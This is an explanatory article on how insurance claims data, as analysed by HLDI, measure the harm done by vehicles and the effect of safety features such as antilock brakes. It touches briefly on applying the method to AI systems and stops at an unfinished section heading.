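# Insurance Claims Data as Evidence of Harm from AI Systems

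## What insurance claims record about harm

An insurance claim is a request for payment under a policy after a loss. Insurers keep a file on each claim and know how many policies ended without one, so their records can show how often a product does damage and what the damage costs. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which three insurance associations set up in 1959, tests vehicles and studies road safety in the United States. Its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), dates from 1972 and analyses claims that competing insurers pool. IIHS's *Member groups* lists the auto insurers and associations that fund both.

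Claims have shown which car safety features work. Electronic stability control, for example, brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. HLDI found that cars with it had overall collision losses 15% to 17% lower, according to IIHS's *Who we are*, and the US government now requires it on new passenger vehicles. Similar records might also show how much harm AI systems do. Researchers have begun this work for driverless cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of liability claims involving Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, with those of human drivers. Chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) are harder to study this way, partly because it isn't obvious what would count as a year of insured chatbot use. The method was developed for car crashes, and a crash is the easiest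 example for seeing what a claim does and doesn't record.

### From crash to payment

Suppose Ruth, driving in Utah, looks away from the road and runs into the back of Omar's car. Both are policyholders, meaning each pays an insurer a price, called the premium, for a policy.

Ruth's car needs $6,000 of repairs, so she makes a first-party claim, a request that her own insurer pay for her own loss. The insurer pays $5,500 because her policy has a $500 deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder bears. The deductible leaves her some reason to take care (insurers call the weakening of care under insurance moral hazard), but it also means that the insurer's file understates the damage. The claim amounts in HLDI's *Collision coverage* (2025), a fact sheet on claim sizes, leave out what policyholders paid themselves, typically $251 to $500. If Ruth had done only $400 of damage, she would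 have had nothing to claim.

Omar's car needs $4,000 of repairs after a collision with Ruth's. He can claim from his own insurer, if he has the right cover, or from Ruth's. A claim on Ruth's insurer is a third-party claim, which draws on the part of her policy that covers harm she is legally responsible for causing to others. Under the process described in the Utah Insurance Department's *Filing an Auto Claim*, Omar pays no deductible. But he has no contract with Ruth's insurer, whose first obligation is to her, and it will make an offer only if it investigates and decides that she was responsible. It may offer him $3,200 if it decides that he was 20% to blame, but nothing if it decides he was 50% to blame.

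If Omar claims on his own insurance instead, his insurer can pay him and then seek the money from Ruth or her insurer. Insurers call this subrogation. The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Your rights when you file a claim* says the demand must include any deductible the customer paid. The same damage can then appear in two insurers' files.

Omar has also hurt his neck, and his treatment costs $8,000. In Utah, the policy covering the car he was in pays the first $3,000 of his medical bills, whoever caused the crash. Only then can he claim against Ruth's insurer, which will usually settle after his treatment ends, which can be long after the crash. Ruth's policy also has a limit, the most her insurer will pay for a loss. Utah drivers must carry at least $30,000 of bodily injury cover for each injured person. If Omar's injuries had cost $200,000 and Ruth had bought the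 minimum, her insurer would have paid him $30,000 and recorded that figure in the file.

Exclusions, the kinds of loss that a policy does not cover, can keep a crash out of the record entirely. Under the Insurance Services Office's *Personal Auto Policy* (2017), a standard US policy form, the insurer provides no liability cover to a driver who causes damage on purpose or who is logged in to a ride-hailing app, even with no passenger in the car. If Ruth had been waiting for a fare on such an app, her personal insurer would have had no payment to record, even though the damage to Omar's car would have been the same.

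### Whose loss each coverage records

US motor policies divide claim payments into separate coverages, and studies of safety features usually report a result for each. Collision coverage pays for crash damage to the policyholder's own vehicle. Property damage liability coverage pays for damage an at-fault driver causes to other people's vehicles and property.

Huang explains in *Auto insurance* that the coverage that pays for crash injuries depends on the state. In the 33 states with a traditional tort system, the at-fault driver's bodily injury liability coverage pays for injuries to people in other vehicles or on the street, and that driver's medical payments coverage (MedPay) pays for injuries to the driver and passengers. In the other 17 states, insurers sell personal injury protection (PIP), a first-party coverage that pays for injuries to people in the insured vehicle regardless of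 who caused the crash.

The contracts are more complicated than this. Utah is one of the 17, yet its drivers must also carry bodily injury liability coverage, and Omar needed both kinds. The Insurance Services Office's form covers collision and medical payments regardless of fault. It pays for damage to the policyholder's car after an impact with another vehicle or object, and for the policyholder's medical bills, even if a car hits them while they are on foot. A count of collision claims will therefore include some crashes that the insured driver did nothing to cause. The two liability coverages are a better guide to the harm that a driver, or a driving system, does to other people.

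### Exposure, frequency, severity and overall loss

A count of claims means little without exposure, the amount of insured activity over which the claims arose. For cars the usual unit is the insured vehicle year: one car with a year's insurance, or two cars with six months each. Claim frequency is the number of claims divided by exposure. Claim severity is the average payment per claim. Multiplying the two gives overall loss, the average cost per unit of exposure:

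overall loss = (claims ÷ exposure) × (payments ÷ claims) = payments ÷ exposure

If 1,000 cars are each insured for a year and their owners make 59 collision claims, claim frequency is 5.9 per 100 insured vehicle years. At an average of $10,267 per claim, insurers pay $605,753, so overall loss is about $606 per insured vehicle year. The claim frequency and average payment are US averages for 2022–24 models, from a companion HLDI sheet also called *Collision coverage* (2025). HLDI gives the overall loss as $604, and the difference comes from rounding.

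The table below gives the averages from four more HLDI sheets of the same date: *Property damage liability coverage* (2025), *Bodily injury liability coverage* (2025), *Medical payment coverage* (2025) and *Personal injury protection coverage* (2025).

| Coverage | Whose loss | Claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years | Average payment per claim | Overall loss per insured vehicle year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
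| Collision | Policyholder (own vehicle) | 59 | $10,267 | $604 |
| Property damage liability | Owners of other vehicles and property | 20 | $6,015 | $118 |
| Bodily injury liability | People in other vehicles or on the road | 7.9 | $24,281 | $193 |
| Medical payments | People in the insured vehicle, tort states | 10.3 | $4,674 | $48 |
| Personal injury protection | People in the insured vehicle, no-fault states | 12.9 | $8,966 | $116 |

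Claim frequency can be below average while claim severity is above it. Small sports cars have about half the average collision claim frequency, but each claim costs more than two and a half times the average, so their overall loss is about a third above average. The low frequency is not good evidence that these cars are less prone to crashing. HLDI notes that sports cars are driven fewer miles than comparable vehicles of the same age, and a vehicle year counts the same however far the car is driven. Their claim frequency would be higher relative to other vehicles if it were measured per mile.

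The choice of coverage can matter just as much. For very large pickups, overall losses under property damage liability are 57% above average, while under MedPay they are 42% below. Huang attributes this to size and weight, since a heavy vehicle does more damage to whatever it hits and protects the people inside it. Someone who looked only at injuries to the pickups' occupants would conclude that the pickups were very safe. There is a similar choice with AI systems, since the losses of the company that uses a system may be quite different from those of its customers or of strangers.

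Frequency also gives a scraped door the same weight as a wreck. About half of all collision claims are for less than $5,000, while the 5% that reach $25,000 or more account for almost a quarter of the money. In a 1999 guide to its injury, collision and theft results, HLDI warned that crashes with serious or fatal injuries are too rare to affect those results much. Sports cars at that time, for example, had high death rates but roughly average injury claim frequencies. This is a weakness for anyone who worries mainly about rare, very large harms from AI.

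### Claims beside other kinds of record

Claims compete with at least three other sources of evidence about harm.

| Record | Who records the event | What triggers a record | Exposure | Who gains from the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | The insurer | Someone asks for payment | In the insurer's own policy files | Insurers, who use it to set prices |
| Laboratory tests | Test engineers | The tester's schedule | Under the tester's control, but perhaps unlike real use | Manufacturers whose products score well |
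| Police reports | A police officer | A call to the police, and usually damage above a threshold or an injury | Only from other data, such as vehicle registrations | Drivers and insurers in a dispute over fault |
| Media-based incident databases | Journalists, then the database's editors | Press coverage | Absent | Publishers, and people arguing for or against regulation |

The biggest advantage of claims data is that they include exposure. According to IIHS's *Membership*, HLDI's data cover the cars that never crashed as well as those that did, along with each policy's limits and deductibles, where the owner keeps the car and who drives it. By contrast, the AI Incident Database is a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. It can establish that a certain kind of failure has happened, and a developer can learn a lot from one well-documented case. But if its entries about chatbots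 doubled in a year, the entries alone would not show whether chatbots had become more dangerous, twice as many people had used them, or reporters had taken more interest.

Police reports are closer to claims, but they miss many crashes. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, estimated that 59.7% of damage-only crashes and 31.9% of injury crashes are missing from police reports, but that all fatal crashes are included. This is partly because state laws don't oblige police to report minor damage. The threshold is $300 in Arizona and $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont, while Pennsylvania's test is whether a vehicle needed towing, so the same damage can be reported in one state and not in another.

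Insurers hear about more of these crashes than the police do. Blincoe and colleagues draw on a 2009–10 survey of roughly 2,300 households that had recently been in a crash. It estimated that drivers reported 78.8% of damage-only cases to an insurer and 64.2% to the police. Insurers' own records suggested that the number of claims was even higher. But 15.3% of cases in the survey were reported to neither. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, list private settlements between drivers among the reasons that police never hear of a crash. Such settlements can also keep crashes out of insurers' records.

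Laboratory tests have a different problem, because manufacturers know the tests in advance. When IIHS began to publish crash test ratings in 1995, about half of vehicles earned one of the two lowest grades. Since the 2013 model year, nearly all have earned the top grade in that original test. IIHS says that manufacturers design cars with its tests in mind, and regards this as the purpose of testing. The cars are probably much safer as a result, but the ratings can't show how much of the improvement carries over to crashes unlike the one in the laboratory. Measuring that requires data from crashes on the road. Developers of AI models also know many of the tests that outsiders will run, so a good score doesn't show how well a model will do in situations unlike those tests.

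### What insurers stand to gain

Insurers lose money when they get these numbers wrong. An insurer that underestimates the losses from a particular car will charge too little and pay the difference itself, while one that overestimates them will charge too much and lose customers to a competitor with better figures. A manufacturer faces no such automatic penalty for publishing a flattering account of its own product.

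The sums at stake for any single car model are modest, though. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, tells car buyers that a vehicle's collision record is unlikely to change their total premium by more than 10%, and will make no difference if their insurer doesn't use HLDI's figures. Premiums also depend on driver characteristics such as age and driving record. So insurers probably have a stronger incentive to be accurate about a whole class of risks than about one model or feature.

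Insurers want to predict their payments accurately, but they also want those payments to be small, so they are not neutral observers. IIHS gives member insurers the reports of its old low-speed bumper tests, which help them judge whether the damage or injury in a claim fits the crash. The reports can expose fraud, but they could also help an insurer resist an honest claim, and then the data would show a smaller payment than the harm warranted, or none.

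Insurers' interests often coincide with the public's. Insurers fought as far as the US Supreme Court to get airbags into cars, which meant fewer injuries for drivers and lower payments for insurers. The interests diverge when a policy excludes a type of loss, because the insurer no longer pays for that loss and has much less reason to find out how often it occurs.

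## Estimating a safety feature's effect from claims

A low claim frequency among cars with a safety feature doesn't show that the feature works, because those cars may also be newer, have more careful owners, or be driven on quieter roads. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) therefore compares cars that are as alike as possible apart from the feature. It then adjusts for the remaining differences with regression, a statistical method for estimating the influence of several factors at once. The procedure barely changed between HLDI's *Volvo collision avoidance features* (2012) and its *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025), although the Volvo study had about 630,000 insured vehicle years of data and the Mazda study had 11.3 million.

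Suppose a manufacturer sells a safety feature as an option, and cars with the feature had 3,010 collision claims in 100,000 insured vehicle years, while comparison cars without it had 7,000 in 200,000.

### Which cars have the feature

Every car has a vehicle identification number (VIN), a code that shows its model and model year and often its trim, meaning the version of the model. If a safety feature is standard on the whole model, an analyst can tell that a car has it from the model name alone. If it is standard only on some trims, the VIN is usually enough. If it is optional, the VIN doesn't show whether a car has it, and the analyst needs the manufacturer's record of what it built into each car.

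Volvo and Mazda each gave HLDI a list of the VINs of cars that had at least one of the features under study. HLDI assumed that cars missing from the list had none of them, so an incomplete list would put equipped cars into the comparison group. If the omissions were random, they would make a useful feature look less effective than it is. For example, suppose cars without the feature have 3.5 claims per 100 vehicle years and cars with it have 3.01, a 14% reduction. If a fifth of the comparison cars had the feature but were missing from the list, that group would average 3.4 claims, and the estimated reduction would be only 11.5%.

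Such errors are sometimes visible in the data, as when a feature is listed on cars that predate its launch. HLDI dropped parking sensors and rear-view cameras from the Volvo study because Volvo's data on them seemed inconsistent. It also left hybrid and electric cars out of the Mazda study because Mazda had supplied no feature information for them, so they would have been counted as unequipped.

Even a perfect list can't show whether a feature was on at the time of a crash. HLDI's Mazda study cites surveys in which most drivers left these systems on. But it also cites a study in which a large majority of Mazda drivers with Traffic Sign Recognition, which displays speed limits and other signs, tended to turn off its audible speeding alert. HLDI therefore estimates the effect of having a feature in the car. Insurers probably want that estimate, but it will understate the feature's effect for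 drivers who use it.

### Choosing comparison cars

The best comparison for an equipped car is the same model from the same model year without the feature. Manufacturers often introduce features when they redesign a car, so a comparison with the previous year's version would also include the effects of the redesign. HLDI's regression therefore includes a separate term for every combination of model and model year. For example, it compares 2016 Mazda CX-5s with other 2016 CX-5s.

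After adjustment for features, drivers and places, the 2017 four-wheel-drive Mazda CX-5 had about 22% more collision claims than the 2016 version. An analyst who ignored model years could easily have attributed that increase to any new equipment.

This doesn't help if another design change arrives in the same model year and on the same cars as the feature, as might happen if an option package also includes better tyres. Researchers can check for this by looking for an effect where the feature shouldn't have one. Curve-adaptive headlights, which turn with the steering wheel, should matter mostly in the dark. According to the Mazda study, HLDI had earlier split claims for the 2010 Mazda 3 by time of day and found that cars with these headlights had significantly fewer claims at night, but found no significant difference during the day. Better tyres would probably have reduced daytime claims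 as well.

Some safety features come on every vehicle of a model, so there are no unequipped ones to compare. Volvo made City Safety, a low-speed automatic braking system, standard on its new XC60, so HLDI had to compare the XC60 with other midsize luxury SUVs. IIHS (2012) reported that the XC60's claim frequency under property damage liability was 27% lower. That difference also reflects everything else that distinguishes the XC60 and its buyers from the other SUVs and theirs, so it is weaker evidence about City Safety than a smaller difference between XC60s with and without the system would have been.

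### Features that come as a bundle

Manufacturers also tend to sell several safety features together, partly because one camera or radar can serve many of them. Most Mazdas with adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set distance from the car ahead) also had lane departure warning and automatic high beams. HLDI excluded the few cars that had only one or two of these three features. It then sorted the front crash prevention systems into six bundles, A to F, with no car in more than one, and estimated one effect for each bundle.

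Subtracting one bundle's result from the next can give a badly wrong estimate of the added feature's effect. Bundle E is Bundle D plus Driver Attention Alert, which suggests a break when it detects signs of fatigue. Property damage liability claims were 30% lower with Bundle D but only 23% lower with Bundle E. HLDI points out that the alert works only in limited conditions. That could explain why it added no benefit, but not why the benefit shrank. The alert seems unlikely to cause crashes, so a better explanation is chance or some other difference between the cars that had each bundle.

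### Counting claims and exposure

The analyst next counts claims and exposure separately for each coverage. State law affects which claims belong in the count. HLDI uses bodily injury liability claims only from the 33 tort states. It has no property damage liability claims from Michigan, where each owner's policy pays for damage to the owner's own car. If the analyst combined claims from states with different laws, and equipped cars sold better in some of those states than in others, the difference in laws could look like an effect of the feature.

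Delays in payment are another problem, particularly for injury claims. When HLDI analysed the Volvo data, insurers had paid only 69% of the bodily injury liability claims. Counting only paid claims would make whichever group had the more recent crashes look safer than it was, and new features are usually on new cars. HLDI's main frequency estimates therefore include claims for which insurers have set money aside but not yet paid.

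The data don't include the type of crash, so HLDI has to count crashes that the feature could not have prevented. If rear-end crashes produce 20% of claims and a feature prevents 40% of those crashes, total claims fall by only 8%. A small reduction in claims in an HLDI bulletin can therefore mean a large effect on the crashes the feature targets.

### From counts to a percentage

For the invented example, the calculation without any adjustment runs as follows.

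1. Claim frequency for equipped cars is 3,010 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0301, or 3.01 claims per 100 insured vehicle years.
2. Claim frequency for comparison cars is 7,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.0350, or 3.50 per 100.
3. The rate ratio is 0.0301 ÷ 0.0350 = 0.86, so equipped cars had 14% fewer claims for the same exposure.
4. The natural logarithm of 0.86 is −0.1508.
5. The standard error of that logarithm, which measures how far it would typically vary by chance, is √(1/3,010 + 1/7,000) = 0.0218.
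6. The 95% confidence interval for the logarithm is −0.1508 ± 1.96 × 0.0218, or −0.1935 to −0.1081.
7. Converting back with the exponential function gives rate ratios of 0.824 to 0.898, or a reduction of about 10% to 18%.

The standard error depends on the assumption that claims follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a count of 3,010 would typically vary by about √3,010, or 55. Real claims aren't quite independent, since one icy morning can produce hundreds. An analyst can check the assumption by comparing the scatter of claims around the model's predictions with the scatter that a Poisson distribution implies. If the variance were twice the mean, the standard error would grow by a factor of √2 and the interval would widen to about 9% to 19%.

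The formula in step 5 also shows that the group with fewer claims largely determines the precision. If the comparison group had only 350 claims in 10,000 vehicle years, the rate ratio would still be 0.86, but the interval would widen to a reduction of between 4% and 23%. Something similar happened with Mazda's Bundle D. Cars with that bundle made up 32% of the exposure, against 13% for Bundle A, yet the standard error for collision claim frequency was about nine times as large. By then Mazda was fitting these systems to most of its cars, so few cars without them were left for comparison. A study's total exposure can therefore be a poor guide to how precisely it estimates the effect of any one feature.

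### Adjusting for drivers and places

The regression for claim frequency has this form:

log(expected claims) = log(exposure) + a + b × feature + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

Here "feature" is 1 for cars that have it and 0 for cars that don't, and x₁, x₂ and so on are covariates, the other characteristics that the analyst adjusts for. The regression estimates a, b and the c's. Exposure has no coefficient because a group with twice the exposure should have twice the claims. Since the equation uses logarithms, each term multiplies the expected number of claims, and b is the logarithm of the rate ratio, which is the claim rate of cars with the feature divided by that of cars that differ only in lacking it. The percentage change in the claim rate is (eᵇ − 1) × 100.

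With no covariates, the invented example gives b = −0.1508, which converts to −14%. HLDI's Volvo study estimated a coefficient of −0.09478 for steering-responsive headlights on property damage liability claims, which means 9.0% fewer claims. A study of several features estimates a separate coefficient for each.

The table lists HLDI's covariates, with an example of each from the Mazda regression for collision claim frequency. The "rated driver" is the person whose details the insurer uses to price the policy. That person may not have been driving when the crash happened.

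| Covariate | Example | Difference in claim frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 2020 against 2023 | −13% |
| Model and model year | 2017 against 2016 CX-5, four-wheel drive | +22% |
| State where the owner keeps the car | Florida against California | −31% |
| Registered vehicles per square mile | Under 100 against 500 or more | −15% |
| Rated driver's age | 14–24 against 30–39 | +30% |
| Rated driver's gender | Male against female | −4% |
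| Rated driver's marital status | Single against married | +20% |
| Deductible (collision only) | Over $1,000 against $251–500 | −38% |
| Insurer's risk class | Nonstandard against standard | +1%, not statistically significant |

Most of these differences are much larger than the effects of individual features. For example, blind spot detection with rear cross traffic alert was associated with a 3.5% reduction in collision claims, and curve-adaptive headlights with a 2.3% reduction. A small error in the adjustment could create or hide an effect of that size.

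The invented example shows what adjustment can do. Suppose the 14% reduction came from the following groups.

| Drivers | Equipped: claims ÷ vehicle years | Per 100 | Comparison: claims ÷ vehicle years | Per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1,003 ÷ 20,000 | 5.0 | 4,000 ÷ 80,000 | 5.0 |
| 25 and over | 2,007 ÷ 80,000 | 2.5 | 3,000 ÷ 120,000 | 2.5 |
| All | 3,010 ÷ 100,000 | 3.0 | 7,000 ÷ 200,000 | 3.5 |

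The feature does nothing for either age group. Equipped cars have fewer claims only because fewer of them have young drivers, and a regression with age as a covariate would estimate an effect of about zero. The confidence interval of 10% to 18% does not reflect this bias, because it accounts only for chance. The age gap here is bigger than the real one, so age alone is unlikely to distort a real study this much, though several smaller differences could add up.

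### Buyers who differ in ways nobody recorded

Adjustment works only for characteristics in the data, and HLDI's covariates don't include miles driven, caution or wealth. If people who buy a feature drive less than others, their lower claim frequency will look like a benefit of the feature. The National Consumers League's *Safety is not for Sale* (2026), a report from a consumer advocacy group, criticizes manufacturers for putting safety technology into expensive packages with moonroofs, leather upholstery and heated seats. Some people may therefore have automatic braking because they wanted heated seats. Richer owners might also pay for small repairs themselves, which would reduce collision claims without preventing any crashes.

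The bias could also go the other way, because drivers who know they are bad at changing lanes have more reason than most to pay for blind spot detection.

HLDI acknowledges that buyers may differ in ways it can't measure. Such differences could explain its result for Mazda's heads-up display, which projects speed, navigation and safety alerts onto the windshield. Cars with the display had significantly fewer claims under all five coverages, from 3% fewer for collision to 9% fewer for bodily injury liability and medical payments. HLDI suggests that drivers benefit from not having to look down. That is plausible, but we would also expect modestly fewer claims under every coverage if the display's buyers were simply safer drivers. A good way to distinguish these explanations is to look at the same people's claims on a vehicle without the feature, as HLDI has done with motorcyclists' car claims.

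### Severity and overall loss

HLDI models claim severity separately, using the same kind of equation but with a gamma distribution, which suits payments because they can't be negative and a few are very large. Because overall loss is frequency multiplied by severity, a feature's effects on them multiply as well. Mazdas with curve-adaptive headlights had 2% fewer collision claims, but the average claim cost 3% more. Since 0.98 × 1.03 is about 1.01, overall losses hardly changed.

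Severity can rise without crashes becoming more violent. One reason is the cost of replacing sensors and other parts. Replacing one of Volvo's steering-responsive headlights cost $1,220, compared with $450 for the basic lamp. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* also mentions that a feature can change the mix of claims. If there are 60 claims of $2,000 and 40 of $12,000, the average is $6,000. A feature that prevents 20 of the cheap ones raises the average to $7,000, even though it makes nobody worse off and cuts total payments from $600,000 to $560,000. HLDI checks for this by estimating frequency separately for cheap, mid-priced and expensive claims.

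### Many results from one study

The Mazda study estimates ten effects on claim frequency (six for bundles and four for separate features) under each of five coverages, or 50 in all. A result is conventionally called "statistically significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. So even if none of the features did anything, about two or three of the 50 estimates would probably be statistically significant.

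Of the 50 tests, 33 gave statistically significant results, and 32 of those were reductions in claims. Chance can't explain the overall pattern, though it may well explain some individual results. The one significant increase was a 6% rise in property damage liability claims with Traffic Sign Recognition. IIHS calls this feature's effects unclear and suggests that the system's limitations or a small sample may be to blame, as only 3% of the exposure came from cars that had it. A small sample could hide a benefit, but it doesn't explain a significant increase, because the significance test already accounts for sample size. Chance across 50 tests, or some difference among the buyers, is a more plausible explanation. The same scepticism should apply to an isolated reduction.

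A strict correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.1% here. The p-values for the collision results for blind spot detection, curve-adaptive headlights and the heads-up display are all well below that. Bundle D's is slightly above it, at 0.11%. Its estimated reduction of 16% is far larger than those of the other three, but the estimate is less precise because Bundle D had few comparison cars.

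### Combining manufacturers

Results from several manufacturers can show whether a feature works in general or only in one company's cars. Analysts usually combine them by averaging the logarithms of the rate ratios, weighting each by one divided by its squared standard error so that more precise estimates count for more.

For example, two HLDI studies estimated how headlights that turn with the steering affect collision claim frequency, one for Mazda and one for Volvo. Mazda's coefficient was −0.0231, with a standard error of 0.0044. Volvo's result was a 0.7% reduction, and its confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.018. Mazda's estimate is more precise, so it gets about 95% of the weight. The combined estimate is a 2.2% reduction, with an interval of roughly 1% to 3%.

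The two estimates differ by less than one standard error of the difference, so they are compatible. If they had differed by much more than chance could explain, the average would have hidden a real difference, perhaps because two manufacturers had given similar names to different technologies. Combining studies also does not remove a bias they share. If careful drivers are more likely to buy the feature, whichever manufacturer sells it, combining ten studies will produce a very precise estimate that is still wrong.

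The headlight results should also be read with caution because the claims that fell were not the ones HLDI had predicted. HLDI expected Volvo's headlights to prevent mainly single-vehicle crashes in which a car runs off the road, which would have reduced collision claims. The clear reductions were instead in property damage liability and bodily injury liability claims. Mazda's headlights later showed a similar pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and the night-time results suggest that the headlights do help.

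### A checklist for published estimates

- **Equipment:** Who supplied the list of equipped cars, and what did the analyst assume about cars that weren't on it?
- **Comparison:** Were there cars of the same model and year without the feature? If not, the estimate compares models.
- **Bundling:** What else came with the feature, including things that have nothing to do with safety?
- **Precision:** How many claims did the smaller group have? Be suspicious if the interval is much narrower than the formula in step 5 would give.
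- **Adjustment:** How far did the estimate move when the analyst added covariates? A large shift suggests that unrecorded differences could matter too.
- **Pattern:** Did claims fall where the feature should help, and stay level where it shouldn't?
- **Selection of results:** How many effects did the study estimate, and did the analyst say beforehand which ones mattered?
- **Measure:** Is the headline figure for frequency, severity or overall loss, and under which coverage?
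- **Replication:** Do other manufacturers' versions show a similar effect, and could the same kind of buyer explain all of them?

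## Antilock brakes: good track tests, little change in claims

Antilock brakes did very well on test tracks, and insurers spent years recommending them. In January 1994 HLDI compared claims for cars with and without them and found almost no difference. Later research showed that the brakes prevent some kinds of crashes, but that cars with them run off the road more often, for reasons nobody has fully explained.

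### What the track tests promised

Braking hard in an emergency can lock a car's wheels, so that they stop turning and the tyres slide. A car with locked front wheels carries straight on however the driver steers, and one with locked rear wheels can spin. An antilock braking system (ABS) detects that a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies that wheel's brake many times a second. The driver only has to keep firm pressure on the pedal and can steer while braking.

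*The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) summarizes NHTSA's tests of 14 vehicles with four-wheel ABS between 1988 and 1991. In 494 emergency stops in a straight line with ABS switched on, the vehicle never swung sideways. With ABS off, vehicles swung sideways in 72 of 88 stops on wet, very slippery road sealant. ABS typically shortened stops by 14% on wet asphalt or concrete and by 5% on dry concrete. It lengthened them by 28% on gravel, which piles up in front of locked wheels and helps stop the car.

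The test drivers were experts who knew to brake firmly, so ordinary drivers might not have done as well. Expectations were still high. Evans's *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* cites a German study that predicted 10% to 15% fewer severe crashes if every car had ABS.

### HLDI's comparison

HLDI compared claims for seven General Motors models that came without ABS in the 1991 model year and had it as standard in 1992. ABS was not optional on these cars in either year, so the results were less likely to reflect careful drivers choosing it. The study covered about 95,000 claims, according to the Roanoke Times' *New Brakes Not Fail-Safe, Study Finds* (1994). The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Lock Brakes Slammed by Insurance Study* reported that claim frequency and the average payment were the same with and without ABS.

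Carmakers replied that the study used a very small sample, and a General Motors spokesman called the data "cursory". As an objection about chance, this was weak, because a 10% reduction would have been obvious in a sample of that size. If the 95,000 claims divided evenly between the two model years, the standard error formula from the previous section gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 percentage points either side of the estimate. HLDI looked at both collision and property damage liability claims, and if only half of the total were collision claims, their interval would be about 1.8 points either side.

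A 2% reduction would have been too small to detect in the claims data, and Evans, who worked for General Motors, argued that ABS should be expected to reduce crashes by about that much. Using police records from five states for the same seven models, he estimated that ABS cut crashes on wet roads by 10%. If a fifth of all crashes happen on wet roads and ABS makes no difference on dry ones, total crashes fall by 2%.

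The comparison across model years was a more serious weakness than the sample size. In Texas, the ratio of wet-road to dry-road crashes was 26% lower for the 1992 versions of these cars than for the 1991 versions. But it was also 10% lower for other 1992 cars than for other 1991 cars, partly because the 1992 cars came onto the road gradually during the year and missed some of the bad weather. After correcting for this difference, Evans attributed an 18% reduction to ABS. In the claims comparison, a bias even a fifth the size of that 10% difference could have hidden a real 2% benefit or produced the appearance of one.

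### Insurers withdraw their discounts

In 1995 USAA, then the fifth-largest US car insurer, told 2.5 million customers that it was ending its discounts of 5% to 10% for cars with antilock brakes. It kept the discounts only in New York, New Jersey and Florida, where the law required them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Insurers Doubt Value of Anti-Lock Brakes*. State Farm, the largest insurer, also offered discounts only in those states and saw no reason to offer them voluntarily. A General Motors executive complained that the insurers dropping the discounts had urged manufacturers to install the brakes. Some executives at brake manufacturers said privately that insurers were cutting costs at their customers' expense.

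Insurers saved money by ending the discounts, so HLDI's result was convenient for them. But it was also embarrassing, because they had promoted ABS for years. Competition also gave them a reason to price cars with ABS accurately. NHTSA, which had no premiums at stake, reached a similar overall result in December 1994.

### What the overall rate hid

NHTSA's *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars* (Kahane, 1994) used police reports, which show the type of crash. Kahane compared the number of crashes that ABS might affect with the number that it should hardly affect, such as those in which the car was hit while standing still. If ABS works, the ratio of the first number to the second should be lower for cars that have it.

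The net effect on all police-reported crashes was close to zero, as in HLDI's study, but some types of crash changed substantially. Fatal crashes between vehicles on wet roads fell by 24%, and fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 27%. Fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road and rolled over or hit a fixed object rose by 28%. Kahane also pointed out that many of the claims HLDI studied came from low-speed collisions, in which ABS would rarely have activated.

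*Fatal crashes of passenger vehicles before and after adding antilock braking systems* (Farmer, Lund and colleagues, 1996) compared vehicles from the last model year without ABS with those from the first model year with it, using only models that had no other significant design changes. Vehicles with ABS were more likely to be in crashes that killed their own occupants and somewhat less likely to be in crashes that killed other people. If nonfatal injuries followed the same pattern, claims would have risen under medical payments coverage and fallen under bodily injury liability, but HLDI's 1994 study did not cover either type of claim.

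ABS also seems to have prevented some rear-end crashes while contributing to others. Evans estimated that on wet roads, cars with ABS were 32% less likely to hit the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, presumably because they stopped sooner than the following driver could. The following driver's insurer would normally pay when an ABS car was hit from behind, so a study of liability claims against drivers of ABS cars would show the reduction in the first kind of crash but miss the increase in the second.

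Two other studies found little change in the total number of crashes. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes an experiment in Munich in which researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without ABS and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. Random assignment rules out the possibility that a certain kind of driver preferred ABS. Evans reports that the two groups had similar crash rates but different types of crash, and that the crashes ABS apparently caused were less severe than those it prevented.

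The other study, which used Canadian insurance data, found 9% fewer claims with ABS but a 10% higher average payment, so overall loss was about the same (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1.00). Evans thought the higher payments might mean that people with ABS drove faster. They could also mean that ABS prevented mainly cheap claims, but then overall loss should have fallen a little.

Kahane and Dang later repeated NHTSA's analysis with crashes from 1995 to 2007. The table gives their estimates for passenger cars.

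| Type of crash | Change in fatal crashes | Change in all police-reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | −1% | −6% |
| Running off the road | +9% | +1% |
| Side of the car hitting a fixed object (part of the row above) | +30% | +20% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | +8% |
| At-fault collision with another vehicle | −4% | −17% |
| At-fault collision with another vehicle on a wet, snowy or icy road | −12% | −37% |

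The 6% reduction in all crashes is statistically significant, with a 90% confidence interval of 4% to 8%, but the 1% and 4% reductions in fatal crashes are not. Kahane and Dang estimated that fitting ABS to every new car and light truck would cost about $6.5 billion a year and save $6.0 billion to $7.6 billion in damage and minor injuries, even if it saved no lives.

NHTSA's own estimate of this benefit from the early 1990s, which came from police reports, was also close to zero. So HLDI may well have been right about those cars in those years, and the benefit may have grown later. Claims are still a blunt measure, and HLDI could not have produced the table from claims alone because its data don't include the type of crash.

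An early study by Padmanaban and Lau, however, found 9% to 11% fewer police-reported crashes per registered vehicle with ABS, according to *Effectiveness of ABS and Vehicle Stability Control Systems* (Burton, Delaney and colleagues, 2004). Farmer and colleagues doubted this figure because a reduction that large should have been visible in insurance claims.

### Did drivers misuse the brakes?

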